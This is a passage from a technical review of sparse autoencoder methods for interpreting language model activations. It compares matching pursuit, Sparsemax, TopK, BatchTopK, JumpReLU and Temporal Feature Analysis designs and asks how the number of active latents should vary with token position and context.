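| 24,576 | 0.059 | 0.051 | 0.489 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.039 |

The Sparsemax SAE has the lowest error in every row, but Wang and colleagues do not give its average L0 on GPT-2, so its lower error may come from using more latents. The rows are also hard to reconcile. TopK's error quadruples when the dictionary doubles from 3,072 to 6,144 latents, then falls to its lowest value at 12,288. A larger dictionary should do at least as well as a smaller one, so something other than size probably differed between the runs. In another comparison, in the appendix, ReLU left 9.8% of the variance unexplained, the Sparsemax SAE 12.9%, TopK 16.9% and BatchTopK 27.8%.

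The main image test measured whether CLIP could still classify a picture when only a few latents per class contributed to the reconstruction. With ten latents per class on ImageNet, accuracy was 42.1% for the Sparsemax SAE, 32.6% for TopK, 27.8% for BatchTopK and 22.2% for ReLU. An ordinary encoder with sparsemax reached 39.7%, while attention with ReLU reached 24.1%, so most of the gain over ReLU came from sparsemax rather than attention. With 50 latents per class, the Sparsemax SAE's lead over BatchTopK shrank to 1.5 percentage points.

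The average L0 on ImageNet was 24. Wang and colleagues suggest that this number can guide the choice of $k$ for other SAEs, and they retrained TopK and BatchTopK with $k = 24$ instead of 32. On a set of food photographs, BatchTopK improved slightly at every number of latents per class. TopK improved in three of five cases, but with all latents in use its accuracy fell from 55% to 48%. This comparison covers one alternative value on one data set, so it is weak evidence that 24 is the right number.

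In Wang and colleagues' method, the magnitude of the learned matrices controls sparsity, as $\lambda$ does in SpaDE, and the loss contains only the reconstruction error. If smaller scores and more active latents reduce that error, training will move toward them. The average of 24 active latents may therefore depend on the starting weights and the length of training as well as on the data. Wang and colleagues also present the lack of a sparsity setting as an advantage, but it leaves a researcher who wants a sparser SAE with no direct way to get one.

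### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit is a signal-processing algorithm from 1993. It starts with the activation minus the decoder bias and repeats three steps on whatever remains unexplained, called the residual $r$:

1. Compute the dot product of $r$ with every direction in the dictionary, and choose the latent $j$ with the largest one.
2. Add that dot product, $z = d_j \cdot r$, to the value of latent $j$.
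3. Subtract $z\,d_j$ from $r$.

With directions of unit length, each round lowers the squared error by exactly $z^2$. It also leaves the residual perpendicular to the direction just used, so a near-copy of that direction will have a small dot product in the next round. In the earlier example, the activation was $d_1 + 0.5\,d_3$ and $d_2$ nearly coincided with $d_1$. TopK chose the wrong pair because it took the two largest pre-activations. Matching pursuit chooses $d_1$ first, which leaves $d_2$ with a dot product of zero, and then chooses $d_3$.

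It can also go wrong, because it never revises an earlier choice. The toy activation from the first section, (1.7, 1.6, 0.6, 0.8), equals $2.0\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_2 + 0.5\,d_3$, but matching pursuit proceeds as follows:

| Round | Latent chosen | Value | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 6.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.30 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.058 |

The first value is too high because it includes part of the contribution of $d_3$, which overlaps with $d_1$. After round 3, no direction has a positive dot product with the residual, so the error stays at 0.058. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen values after every round and would reconstruct this activation exactly.

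### Stopping at a set error

Matching pursuit can run for a set number of rounds, which makes it a sequential version of TopK. It can also run until the error falls below a target, in which case the number of latents depends on the activation. The toy activation gets two latents with a target of 0.2 and three with a target of 0.1. Its error never falls below 0.05, so a search with that target needs a second condition to end it when the error stops shrinking.

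This rule comes the closest of these to measuring local dimension. It resembles Li and Sarwate's count of principal components, but it uses learned directions and applies to a single activation.

Suppose the 6-dimensional and 126-dimensional clusters from the five-cluster experiment are both centred on the decoder bias and have a total variance of 1, and the dictionary has latents for both signs of every direction. A fixed threshold of 0.3 activates about 3 latents on a typical point of the 6-dimensional cluster and almost none on the 126-dimensional one, whose coordinates are too small. Adding latents until only 10% of the squared length is left unexplained takes about 3 for the first cluster and 56 for the second. These counts are lower than the dimensions because each point has some coordinates small enough to leave out, but they rise roughly in proportion to the dimension.

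Following local dimension has a drawback when much of that dimension comes from random variation. In the earlier example of a stable component with weak random variation over 100 directions, a 10% error target takes about 33 latents instead of one, and all but one of them represent the random variation. Unlike a common threshold, an error target also keeps adding latents to a difficult activation even if each one barely reduces the error.

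Tiling and features of constant strength can still make the number of active latents differ from local dimension under any selection rule. If the target is an absolute error instead of a share of the squared length, longer activation vectors will also need more latents.

Choosing latents one at a time also takes more computation, and the steps can't run in parallel. A TopK encoder for GPT-2 Small with 12,288 latents needs about 9 million multiplications per activation, while a hundred rounds of matching pursuit need about 900 million. Storing the overlap between every pair of directions avoids most of this arithmetic, but the table has 151 million entries and the rounds must still run in order. If the rounds continue until the error reaches a target, some activations in a batch need more rounds than others, and the whole batch takes as long as its slowest activation.

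### Similar scores and unexplained error

Sparsemax and an error target respond to different properties of an activation. The table compares them when the scores are plain dot products and matching pursuit stops at a squared error of 0.01:

| Activation | Scores | Active under sparsemax | Active under matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong and two weak components, all perpendicular | 2.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
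| Three similar components, all perpendicular | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| One component, with two near-copies in the dictionary | 0.6, 0.59, 0.58 | 3 | 1 |

Sparsemax activates more latents when several score almost equally, whether they represent separate components or the same one. Matching pursuit adds a latent when those already chosen leave too much of the activation unexplained, so duplicates don't raise its count. The first activation has three components that could vary independently and the last has only one, so matching pursuit's count matches the dimension in both cases and sparsemax's matches in neither. Training may narrow the difference between the methods, because an encoder can learn to give near-copies lower scores.

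### Tests of matching-pursuit SAEs

Costa, Fel and colleagues introduced MP-SAE, a matching-pursuit SAE, in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) and a shorter companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). MP-SAE has no encoder matrix because it also uses the decoder's directions to choose latents. Training adjusts those directions to reduce the reconstruction error left after the last latent is chosen.

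On activations from four image models (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT), MP-SAE explained more variance than ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at similar sparsity. It also reconstructed handwritten digits best. The latents it selected first tended to resemble whole digits, and later ones added strokes. Its dictionary directions overlapped more than those of the other SAEs, but the latents active together on one input overlapped less.

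MP-SAE can also use more latents per token after training than during training. When Costa and colleagues raised this number on DINOv2 activations, MP-SAE's error kept falling, while TopK's often rose once the number exceeded its training value. They saw the same pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories, using SAEs with 100 latents per token, but only after enough training. They suggest one could therefore choose a level of reconstruction instead of a number of latents.

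*From Flat to Hierarchical* does use an error-based stop, but only on artificial data. An appendix describes a tree of 20 concepts in a 20-dimensional space, in which each input contains either one concept or a parent and its child. MP-SAE's search ended when the length of the residual fell below 0.05, about 3% of a typical concept's strength, or when the set of active latents stopped changing. When concepts at the same level had a correlation of 0 or 0.3, MP-SAE recovered the correct concepts and their strengths. Each concept's strength varied independently, so the correct number of latents was also the local dimension. This result is encouraging, but the inputs had no noise, and MP-SAE only had to distinguish inputs with one concept from inputs with two.

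The experiments on image models and on the small language model set the number of latents in advance, as does a later test in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026). The test's artificial training data contain a varying number of features, from one up to a maximum, but its matching-pursuit SAEs run for a fixed number of rounds between 0 and 32. *SynthSAEBench* leaves out early stopping because it complicates training and "has not been shown to improve results". *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* applies matching pursuit with an error threshold to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, but the threshold determines which activations are added to the dictionary, not how many latents each token gets.

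Matching pursuit looks less promising on larger language models. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) tested how well 1 or 16 latents could predict known properties of text across more than 140 data sets. Every MP-SAE did noticeably worse than the traditional SAEs. The MP-SAEs also seemed very prone to feature absorption, which MP-SAE had avoided on the artificial tree. One possible reason is that matching pursuit chooses the best-fitting latent first. If the direction for "short" includes part of "starts with S", choosing "short" first removes that part from the residual and leaves nothing for the general "starts with S" latent to explain.

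*SynthSAEBench* found a related problem on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, about 34 of them present at a time. MP-SAE explained the most variance of the five designs tested but was poor at recovering the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the other SAEs explained less of the variance. MP-SAE explained more, but its latents matched the true features less well. They conclude that it exploits chance overlaps. After a few rounds, the residual consists partly of errors left by earlier choices, and in a large dictionary some direction will usually fit those errors, whether or not its feature is present. A stopping rule based on error would count these latents too, so when features overlap, the count could rise even if the number of features and the local dimension did not.

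## How the number of active latents changes with position and context

Under most of the adaptive rules, the number of active latents varies from token to token, so researchers could count them at each position and in each kind of text. Few papers seem to report these counts, and most give only the average L0. Studies of the model's activations have found that they vary more across texts at late positions than at early ones, but this doesn't imply that each late activation needs more latents.

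### Counts on individual tokens

Bussmann and colleagues plotted how many latents a BatchTopK SAE activated on each token. The number ranged from one to more than 80. The beginning-of-sequence token had low counts, which form a peak at the low end of the plot, but they did not report which tokens had the highest counts. Their sequences had at most 128 tokens, so the plot does not cover long texts.

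Results in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* give a rough idea of how much the highest counts contribute to explained variance. A BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 19.7 active latents per token, explained 72.9% of the variance. Keeping only the 20 largest values on each token lowered this to 71.7%, but keeping the 40 largest left it at 72.9%. Either few tokens had more than 40 active latents, or the extra latents contributed almost nothing. On Pythia-160M, the limit of 20 lowered explained variance by only 0.2 percentage points.

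The same paper reports a ratio closely related to the number of active latents on each type of word. For nouns, for example, it takes the share of a group of latents' activity that falls on nouns and divides it by the share of tokens that are nouns. For all latents together, this ratio would equal the average number of active latents on nouns divided by the average on all tokens. But the paper calculates it separately for fifths of its own SAE's latents, ranked by how long their signal lasts. Latents with a short-lived signal are disproportionately active on nouns, and those with a long-lived signal are disproportionately active on punctuation and conjunctions. These tendencies partly cancel, so it is unclear whether more latents are active on a noun than on a comma.

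### The beginning-of-sequence token

The beginning-of-sequence token is a marker placed before the text. In a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, this token's activation at a given layer is the same for every text. The activation is therefore a single point, which has dimension zero, and one latent is enough to reconstruct it. The low number of active latents on this token fits the expected link between dimension and active latents, but it is weak evidence about ordinary words, whose activations change with context.

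The token also has little effect on the average. If most sequences have 128 tokens, this token makes up slightly less than 1% of the data. With $k = 32$, activating only one latent on it leaves 31 slots for the rest of the sequence, or about a quarter of a latent more for each of the other tokens.

A latent's value at the first position can also be nearly constant. In several SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the third most frequently active latent always represented the first position, where its most common value was between 14.6 and 14.8. It was active on about 30% of all tokens, but its values on later tokens were much smaller and had no apparent meaning. Gao and colleagues suspect that the smaller values were interference from other directions that overlap with the latent's direction.

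Many researchers now leave such tokens out. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained without the beginning-of-sequence token or any activation whose norm is more than ten times a reference value. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they also left out the fixed prefix that opens the user's turn, because its activations have very large norms and are the same in every document. Counts from these SAEs would be better evidence about ordinary text.

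### Reconstruction error by position and kind of text

Lieberum and colleagues measured how reconstruction error changes over sequences of 1,024 tokens, leaving out special tokens. They used JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error started close to zero and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. In the residual stream, it then kept rising more and more slowly. For attention layer outputs, it was nearly flat after about 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly.

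The error may be low at the start because an SAE with a large dictionary could learn some of the activations there individually. Few tokens precede the second or third position, and many texts open with the same words, so nearly identical activations recur throughout the training data.

Rising error doesn't reveal whether the active count rises too. Suppose all latent directions are perpendicular and the threshold is 0.3:

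| Coordinates of the activation | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of size 0.5 and 10 of size 0.2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 of size 0.5 and 30 of size 0.2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 6 of size 0.5 and 10 of size 0.2 | 6 | 0.4 |

If later activations gained only weak components, the reconstruction error would rise but the number of active latents would not, whereas gaining only strong components would raise just the number of active latents. The measured rise in error therefore suggests that later activations contain more variation that the SAE leaves out, either because that variation is too weak or because the dictionary has no suitable direction for it.

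Comparisons between kinds of text have the same limitation. Lieberum and colleagues also measured how much the reconstructions harmed the model's predictions on several collections of text. The harm was smallest on formulaic mathematics problems and largest on multilingual European Parliament proceedings, which they suspect is because the training data was mostly English. A poor fit between the dictionary and the text can raise the error even when the dimension is the same.

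*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports counts by position, but for a language model's own neurons. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with an L1 penalty to keep most neurons at zero, the very first tokens had far more non-zero neurons than later ones. Neurons compute a change to the residual stream, whereas an SAE reconstructs the residual stream itself, so the two counts could move in opposite directions. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that activity always grows with context. AdaptiveK's limits rose slightly with position, but they came from predicted text-complexity ratings.

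### Dimension across texts at a fixed position

Lubana and colleagues provide the main evidence that activations become more varied over a text. They took activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B on samples from the Pile, a large collection of text. At each position, they estimated the dimension of the activations from many different texts. Better-known estimators were too slow or levelled off too early, so they defined their own. It scales $M$ activations to length 1 and compares every pair:

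$$\hat{d} = \frac{M(M-1)}{\sum_{i \ne j} (x_i \cdot x_j)^2}$$

The squared dot product of two activations is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the activations are spread evenly over $m$ perpendicular directions, the average squared dot product of random pairs is $1/m$, so the estimate is $m$. If the directions have unequal shares of the squared length, the estimate is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For example, shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give an estimate of 2.7.

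The estimate rose steadily with position in both models. When Lubana and colleagues shuffled the activations of each text among its positions, the estimate stayed nearly constant, which confirms that the rise depends on token order. However, shuffling makes the data statistically the same at every position, so the estimate had to stay constant apart from sampling error.

Part of the rise could come from a change in what activations have in common. The estimator does not subtract the mean activation, so a component that is the same in every text lowers the estimate. Suppose the rest of the squared length is spread evenly over 100 other directions. The estimate is about 4 when the shared component accounts for 50% of the squared length, 11 at 30%, and 55 at 10%, even though the activations vary in 100 directions in all three cases.

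The estimate also measures the spread across texts, not the local dimension around one activation. For example, ten topics might each have a direction perpendicular to the others. The estimate is 10 whether each text is about one topic or covers all ten with strengths that vary independently around zero. But each activation lies along one direction and needs one latent in the first case, while it needs ten latents in the second.

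The formulas in the paper's appendix assume that each activation is a weighted sum of dictionary directions. They average the squared weight of each direction over all texts at a position, then calculate how many directions have a substantial share. Because the averaging comes first, the result can be the same whether each text uses a few directions or many.

We would expect the spread across texts to grow even if the active count did not. At the second position, the activation depends on only one ordinary token. At the hundredth, it can depend on 99, so far more contexts are possible. Measuring local dimension by position would require finding each activation's near neighbours among activations at the same position, which this method doesn't do.

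### How much of an activation comes from context

Lubana and colleagues also tested how well a weighted sum of earlier activations from the same text could reproduce the current one. The previous 500 activations explained up to 80% of its variance. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, 500 random directions would explain about 22% of the variance of a randomly oriented vector. Activations from unrelated text would probably do better than that, because all activations tend to lie along certain directions, but 80% still suggests that a lot of content persists from token to token.

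Context carried in an activation doesn't necessarily increase the number of active latents. It could be one strong component, such as the topic, or many separate details. But a standard SAE encodes each activation separately, so it has to use latents to represent the same context again at every token.

### Do SAEs assume a constant count?

Lubana and colleagues argue that standard SAEs assume the number of active latents does not change over time. They interpret the training loss in terms of probability. In this view, the sparsity penalty corresponds to a prior, which describes how likely different latent values are before taking the activation into account. If $R(f_t)$ is the penalty on the latent values at position $t$, the prior is

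$$P(f_1, \dots, f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(f_t)}$$

The total penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product of identical factors, one per token. This makes the active counts at different positions independent, with the same distribution. Lubana and colleagues conclude that SAEs assume a roughly constant count, which conflicts with the growing dimension of the activations.

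The conclusion is correct for TopK, since the count is always $k$ if enough pre-activations are positive. If later activations need more than $k$ latents, the error rises or similar activations get different latents, as in the earlier support-switching proposition.

For rules based on a threshold or a constant penalty, the conclusion is too strong. Two counts with the same distribution can still differ greatly, and the prior describes the latents before the SAE processes any activation. The counts the SAE produces depend on the data, so a later activation with more strong components gets more latents. BatchTopK's count already depends on position, since it is low on the beginning-of-sequence token.

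During training, BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents in a batch, so later tokens can get more latents only if other tokens get fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this budget and the limit no longer applies. The JumpReLU variant with a target count is more restrictive, because its penalty for an additional latent on a token grows with the number already active on that token.

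These rules do not, however, account for expected growth in the count, which could matter for weak pre-activations. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 0.09$, the best threshold was 0.42 when a pre-activation just above it reflected a real direction three quarters of the time. If that share rose to 95% later in a text, the best threshold there would be 0.32. JumpReLU has to use one compromise threshold for both positions, so it would miss some real directions late in the text and activate some false ones early on. The dimension estimates do not show whether the reliability of pre-activations changes this much with position.

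The JumpReLU SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues could use more latents at later positions, but their error still rose with position. Letting the number of active latents vary evidently doesn't keep the error constant over a text. This is not necessarily a fault, because a penalty that is the same for every token is meant to leave out weak components.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which applies sparsity only to the part of an activation that earlier tokens do not explain. It works as follows:

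1. An encoder turns the current activation and the earlier ones into lists of latent values.
2. An attention layer compares the current list with the earlier lists and forms a weighted average of the earlier ones. This average is the predicted code, and most of its values can be non-zero.
3. The decoder turns the predicted code into a vector and subtracts it from the activation.
4. TopK or BatchTopK selects a few latents to represent the remainder. These form the novel code.

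The reconstruction is the sum of the two parts. "Predicted" is a loose term, because the current activation helps determine which earlier tokens the attention layer uses.

Each cell below gives the error and the share of variance explained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B after training on a billion activations.

| Text | TopK | BatchTopK | Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.155, 71% | 0.152, 72% | 0.139, 73% |
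| Web text | 0.144, 78% | 0.139, 79% | 0.139, 79% |
| Code | 0.154, 75% | 0.149, 75% | 0.152, 75% |

The error here is probably the squared error divided by the activation's squared length. It can't be divided by the variance, since the error and the variance explained don't add up to 1. Temporal Feature Analysis has about 9% less error than BatchTopK on stories, the same error on web text and slightly more on code. Using only the prediction, without a novel code, gave much larger errors of 0.34 to 0.38.

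On web text, the sparse novel part still explains 66% of the variance. The predicted part explains only 17% when used alone, even though it supplies about 80% of the reconstruction's length. A component that is long but explains little variance must be similar on most tokens. Much of what the predicted part removes may therefore be a nearly constant offset, which a standard SAE could represent with its decoder bias or a few latents.

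The two parts capture different things. Lubana and colleagues split each story's activations into a slowly changing half and a rapidly changing half, then measured how similar each half was to the latent values. The predicted code scored 0.75 against the slow half and 0.18 against the fast half. TopK's latents scored 0.35 and 0.54, so they mostly follow what changes from token to token.

Temporal Feature Analysis doesn't let the sparse count grow with position either. With TopK, the novel code has the same number of latents on every token, and any growing load from the context has to go into the predicted code. If both codes count, the number of non-zero latents is very high. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports a separate training run with $k = 20$ for the novel code:

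| Model | Method | Non-zero values the decoder reads | Variance explained | With only the 20 largest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 19 | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Pythia-160M | Temporal Feature Analysis | 2,661 | 91.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 20 | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Temporal Feature Analysis | 3,678 | 62.3% | 29.4% |

Temporal Feature Analysis explained less variance than BatchTopK here, whereas Lubana and colleagues found them about equal. The new run used half as many training tokens, which may be too few for an attention layer with about a billion parameters. But the method depends on thousands of small values by design, so comparing its $k$ with an ordinary SAE's is misleading.

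Lubana and colleagues defend the dense predicted code by arguing that its values do not vary independently. Over a sequence, the code varied in only about 20 to 30 effective directions, compared with about 400 for the novel code. They consider this another kind of simplicity, which counting non-zero latents does not measure.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted part made up most of the reconstruction at the middle of the model but not at layer 26, about four fifths of the way through. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the model discards context at that depth and mainly processes information about the next token. If so, standard SAEs might suit later layers better than middle ones.

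### Latents that follow position or persist

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examines latents of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. It reports that the directions of some of these latents encode the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. The researchers identified them by correlating this distance with the projection of each activation onto the latent's direction, using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. The correlations include tokens where the latent is inactive, so they do not show how the number of active latents changes with position.

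Such latents probably change the count very little, even though position affects which of them are active. Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair contributes about one active latent at any position. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the most frequently active latent became more active later in the text and was active on about 40% of tokens. The second most frequent was more active earlier and was active on about 35%. Together they add about 0.75 to the average L0.

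Other designs encourage latents to stay active across tokens. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve a fifth of the dictionary for general concepts and train those latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens. They still use BatchTopK, with an average of 20 active latents per token, so if more of these represent a persistent topic, fewer remain for the current word.

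*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* instead carries latent values forward. BatchTopK selects new values $a_j$ for each token, and the decoder reads a running state $h_j$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \gamma_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \gamma_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

The SAE learns a separate $\gamma_j$ between 0 and 0.999 for each latent. On average, about 22 latents per token got new values, but the state had 476 non-zero values on Pythia-160M and 560 on Gemma 2 2B. These larger counts mean little by themselves, because a value that shrinks by a constant factor at each token approaches zero without reaching it. With only the 20 largest values, the SAE explained 68.9% of the variance on Gemma, compared with 72.5% with the full state.

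The same work measured how long content persists under ordinary SAEs. After a latent was active, later activations remained shifted along its direction, and the shift shrank roughly as the number of tokens elapsed to the power −0.32. The exponent was about −0.9 in text made of sentences from unrelated documents. At these rates, the shift after 64 tokens would be 26% of its one-token size in normal documents and 2% in the mixed text.

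Slow fading is a reason to expect the active count to rise at first and then level off. If a latent had a pre-activation of 1 at the token after its concept appeared, it would stay above a threshold of 0.3 for about 43 tokens at the slower measured rate of fading and about four at the faster one. If every token in a normal document introduced new content like this, then at the slower rate the count would grow for about 40 tokens before old latents dropped out as fast as new ones appeared. This is only an illustration, because the measured rates describe a typical latent and individual latents vary widely.

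An ordinary SAE seems to lose little by ignoring the latents of earlier tokens. Adding a weighted copy of the previous token's latent values to a BatchTopK reconstruction removed only 0.89% of the error on Pythia-160M and about 0.4% on Gemma 2 2B. The correction could use only latents that were active at one earlier position, so a method that combined many positions might remove more.

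## Setting the average and judging whether adaptation helps

An adaptive rule varies the number of active latents from token to token, but researchers usually still have to choose the average, either directly or through a penalty or an error target. They have mostly treated this choice as a trade-off with no right answer. They train SAEs at several settings, plot error against average L0, and prefer the design with the lowest curve.

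Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct average number of active latents, and that an SAE with too few learns the wrong directions while doing well on these plots. If so, the evidence for adaptive rules is weaker than it looks, because most of it consists of such plots.

### Toy data with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from known features, so they could compare each latent with the true features. The smallest data set had five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so an activation contained two on average. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 2 active latents learned all five features. An SAE with an average of 1.8 did not, even though its training started from the correct solution. Its latents for the other four features each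 absorbed some of the feature they were correlated with.

When the correlation was negative, those latents absorbed a negative amount of the first feature instead. This could matter a lot for language, where most pairs of concepts rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

A larger data set had 50 features with random correlations and an average of 11 present per input. SAEs were trained on it with averages of 5, 11 and 18 active latents. At 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 18, some latents were blends of features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was at least partly wrong, and the latents for common features were among the worst.

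More training would not fix this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand from the 50 correct directions and limited it to an average of 5 active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the wrong directions reached 2.73. Training minimises this error, so it moves the SAE away from the correct directions.

Too low an average can also do damage that remains after the average is corrected. In another test, the average moved gradually to the correct value of 11 and stayed there for the last sixth of training. An SAE that started at 20 still learned the right features, but one that started at 2 kept many wrong ones. This is a reason to start high, as Makhzani and Frey did in 2013 to keep all their units in use.

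### Why a tight limit rewards mixing

The paper's first theorem covers two perpendicular features and an SAE that can activate only one latent at a time. Suppose both features have strength 1, and 40% of activations contain only the first, 40% contain both and 20% contain neither. The correct dictionary misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average error is 0.4. If the first latent instead mixes the first and second features in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, the error is 0.31 when the first feature is alone and 0.08 when both are present, and the average falls to 0.154. The SAE could reach zero error by keeping the first latent on the first feature and pointing the second along the sum of both features.

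The second theorem extends this to any number of features under TopK with a limit of $K$. With the correct dictionary, there are activations where latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present, but feature $j$'s latent is not among the $K$ selected. Tilting latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ recovers part of feature $j$ and lowers the squared error on these activations by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the two strengths. On all other activations, the tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small. With both strengths equal to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error falls by about 0.20 where feature $j$ is present but its latent is not selected, and rises by 0.01 where feature $j$ is absent. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error, so the correct dictionary is not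 even a local minimum.

The theorem always predicts positive mixing because strengths are positive, but the trained SAEs showed negative mixing under negative correlation and none under zero correlation. The decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out, probably explains the difference. The bias can supply the average missing amount of every feature, so a latent only has to correct for departures from that average. Under BatchTopK, this departure is zero for uncorrelated features and negative for negatively correlated ones.

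### When the number of features varies

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their results in terms of the average, but the second theorem only requires some activations to have more than $K$ features. Suppose half of all activations contain one feature and half contain three. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ has the right average, but has a spare slot on the first half and misses a feature on the second. By the theorem, training would push its latents towards mixtures of features. BatchTopK with the same average could activate one latent on the first half and three on the second, which would remove this pressure.

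In the five-feature data with no correlation between features, 32% of activations contain three or more features, so TopK with $k = 2$ would be too low on about a third of the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not train TopK SAEs, which they expected to behave like BatchTopK SAEs because the two designs are so similar. The claim that an adaptive count protects latents from mixing is therefore an inference from the theorem.

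The most direct comparison, however, favored TopK, which fixes the number of active latents per token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created activations from 3,200 random directions, or features, in a 100-dimensional space. Features occurred independently, averaging 20 per activation, and about 44% of activations contained more than 20. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered only three features and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none. In a second data set, where some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

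TopK's success here is consistent with the theorem, because the predicted mixing is tiny. When a given latent is active, each of the other 3,199 features is present but left out less than 0.1% of the time. Together, the resulting tilts would change the latent's direction by only a few percent. That is too little to prevent recovery, since a feature counted as recovered if a latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

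The failure of BatchTopK is harder to explain. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. The extreme overlap between features may also matter. With 20 random features present in 100 dimensions, dozens of absent features have dot products with the activation as large as a typical present feature's strength. BatchTopK compares values across activations, so it may give extra latents to activations with more interference instead of those with more features. The number of features present also varied only moderately, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A better test of adaptation would keep the average fixed but vary the number more between activations, and use features that overlap less.

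### Finding the average in a language model

The true number of features in a language model's activations is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same extra feature, their directions overlap. For example, if two otherwise perpendicular latents of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along a third feature, their cosine similarity is 0.09 instead of 0. The proposed measure averages the absolute similarity over all pairs of the $h$ latents:

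$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

On the 50-feature data, this measure was lowest at the true average of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. JumpReLU also settled near 11 by itself over a wide range of penalties. When the SAE had only 25 latents, the measure was lowest near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. The right average therefore depends on dictionary size as well as the data.

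They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when the average number of active latents per token fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict known properties of a text, also worked best near 200. At layer 12 of Gemma, they estimated that the correct average was 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had averages below 100.

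An average of 200 is also well above most of the local dimensions researchers have measured in language models, although those measurements come from other models. Features of constant strength could explain some of this gap, since they add nothing to local dimension.

The estimate of 200 is rough. At layer 5 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is nearly flat over a long range, and its minimum is somewhere in that range, not at the bend near 200. The estimate agrees with probing only if it is read from the bend instead of the minimum. The measure also assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular. Latents that tile a curve, like the character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, have to overlap, so a correct dictionary might not have the lowest score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out averages that are clearly too low. They tried adjusting the average automatically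 during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$, which worked on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

One average may not suit every latent. In a BatchTopK SAE with an average of 750 active latents per token, most latents had smaller dot products with typical activations than at 200, which suggests less mixing. But a group of latents had unusually large dot products. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK on probing at such high averages, perhaps because each of its latents has its own threshold.

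### What a lower error can mean

The main argument for letting the number of active latents vary was that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK. Bussmann and colleagues measured this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with $k$ at 16, 32 and 64, far below the estimated best average of 200 to 250 for that layer. The best average for their smaller dictionary is probably lower, but 16 is very likely still too few. When $k$ is too low, an SAE can reduce its error by mixing correlated features, so BatchTopK's advantage could come from distributing latents better across tokens or from mixing features more effectively. In the SoftSAE experiments on the same layer, TopK and BatchTopK explained almost exactly the same share of the variance at targets of 160 and 320 active latents per token.

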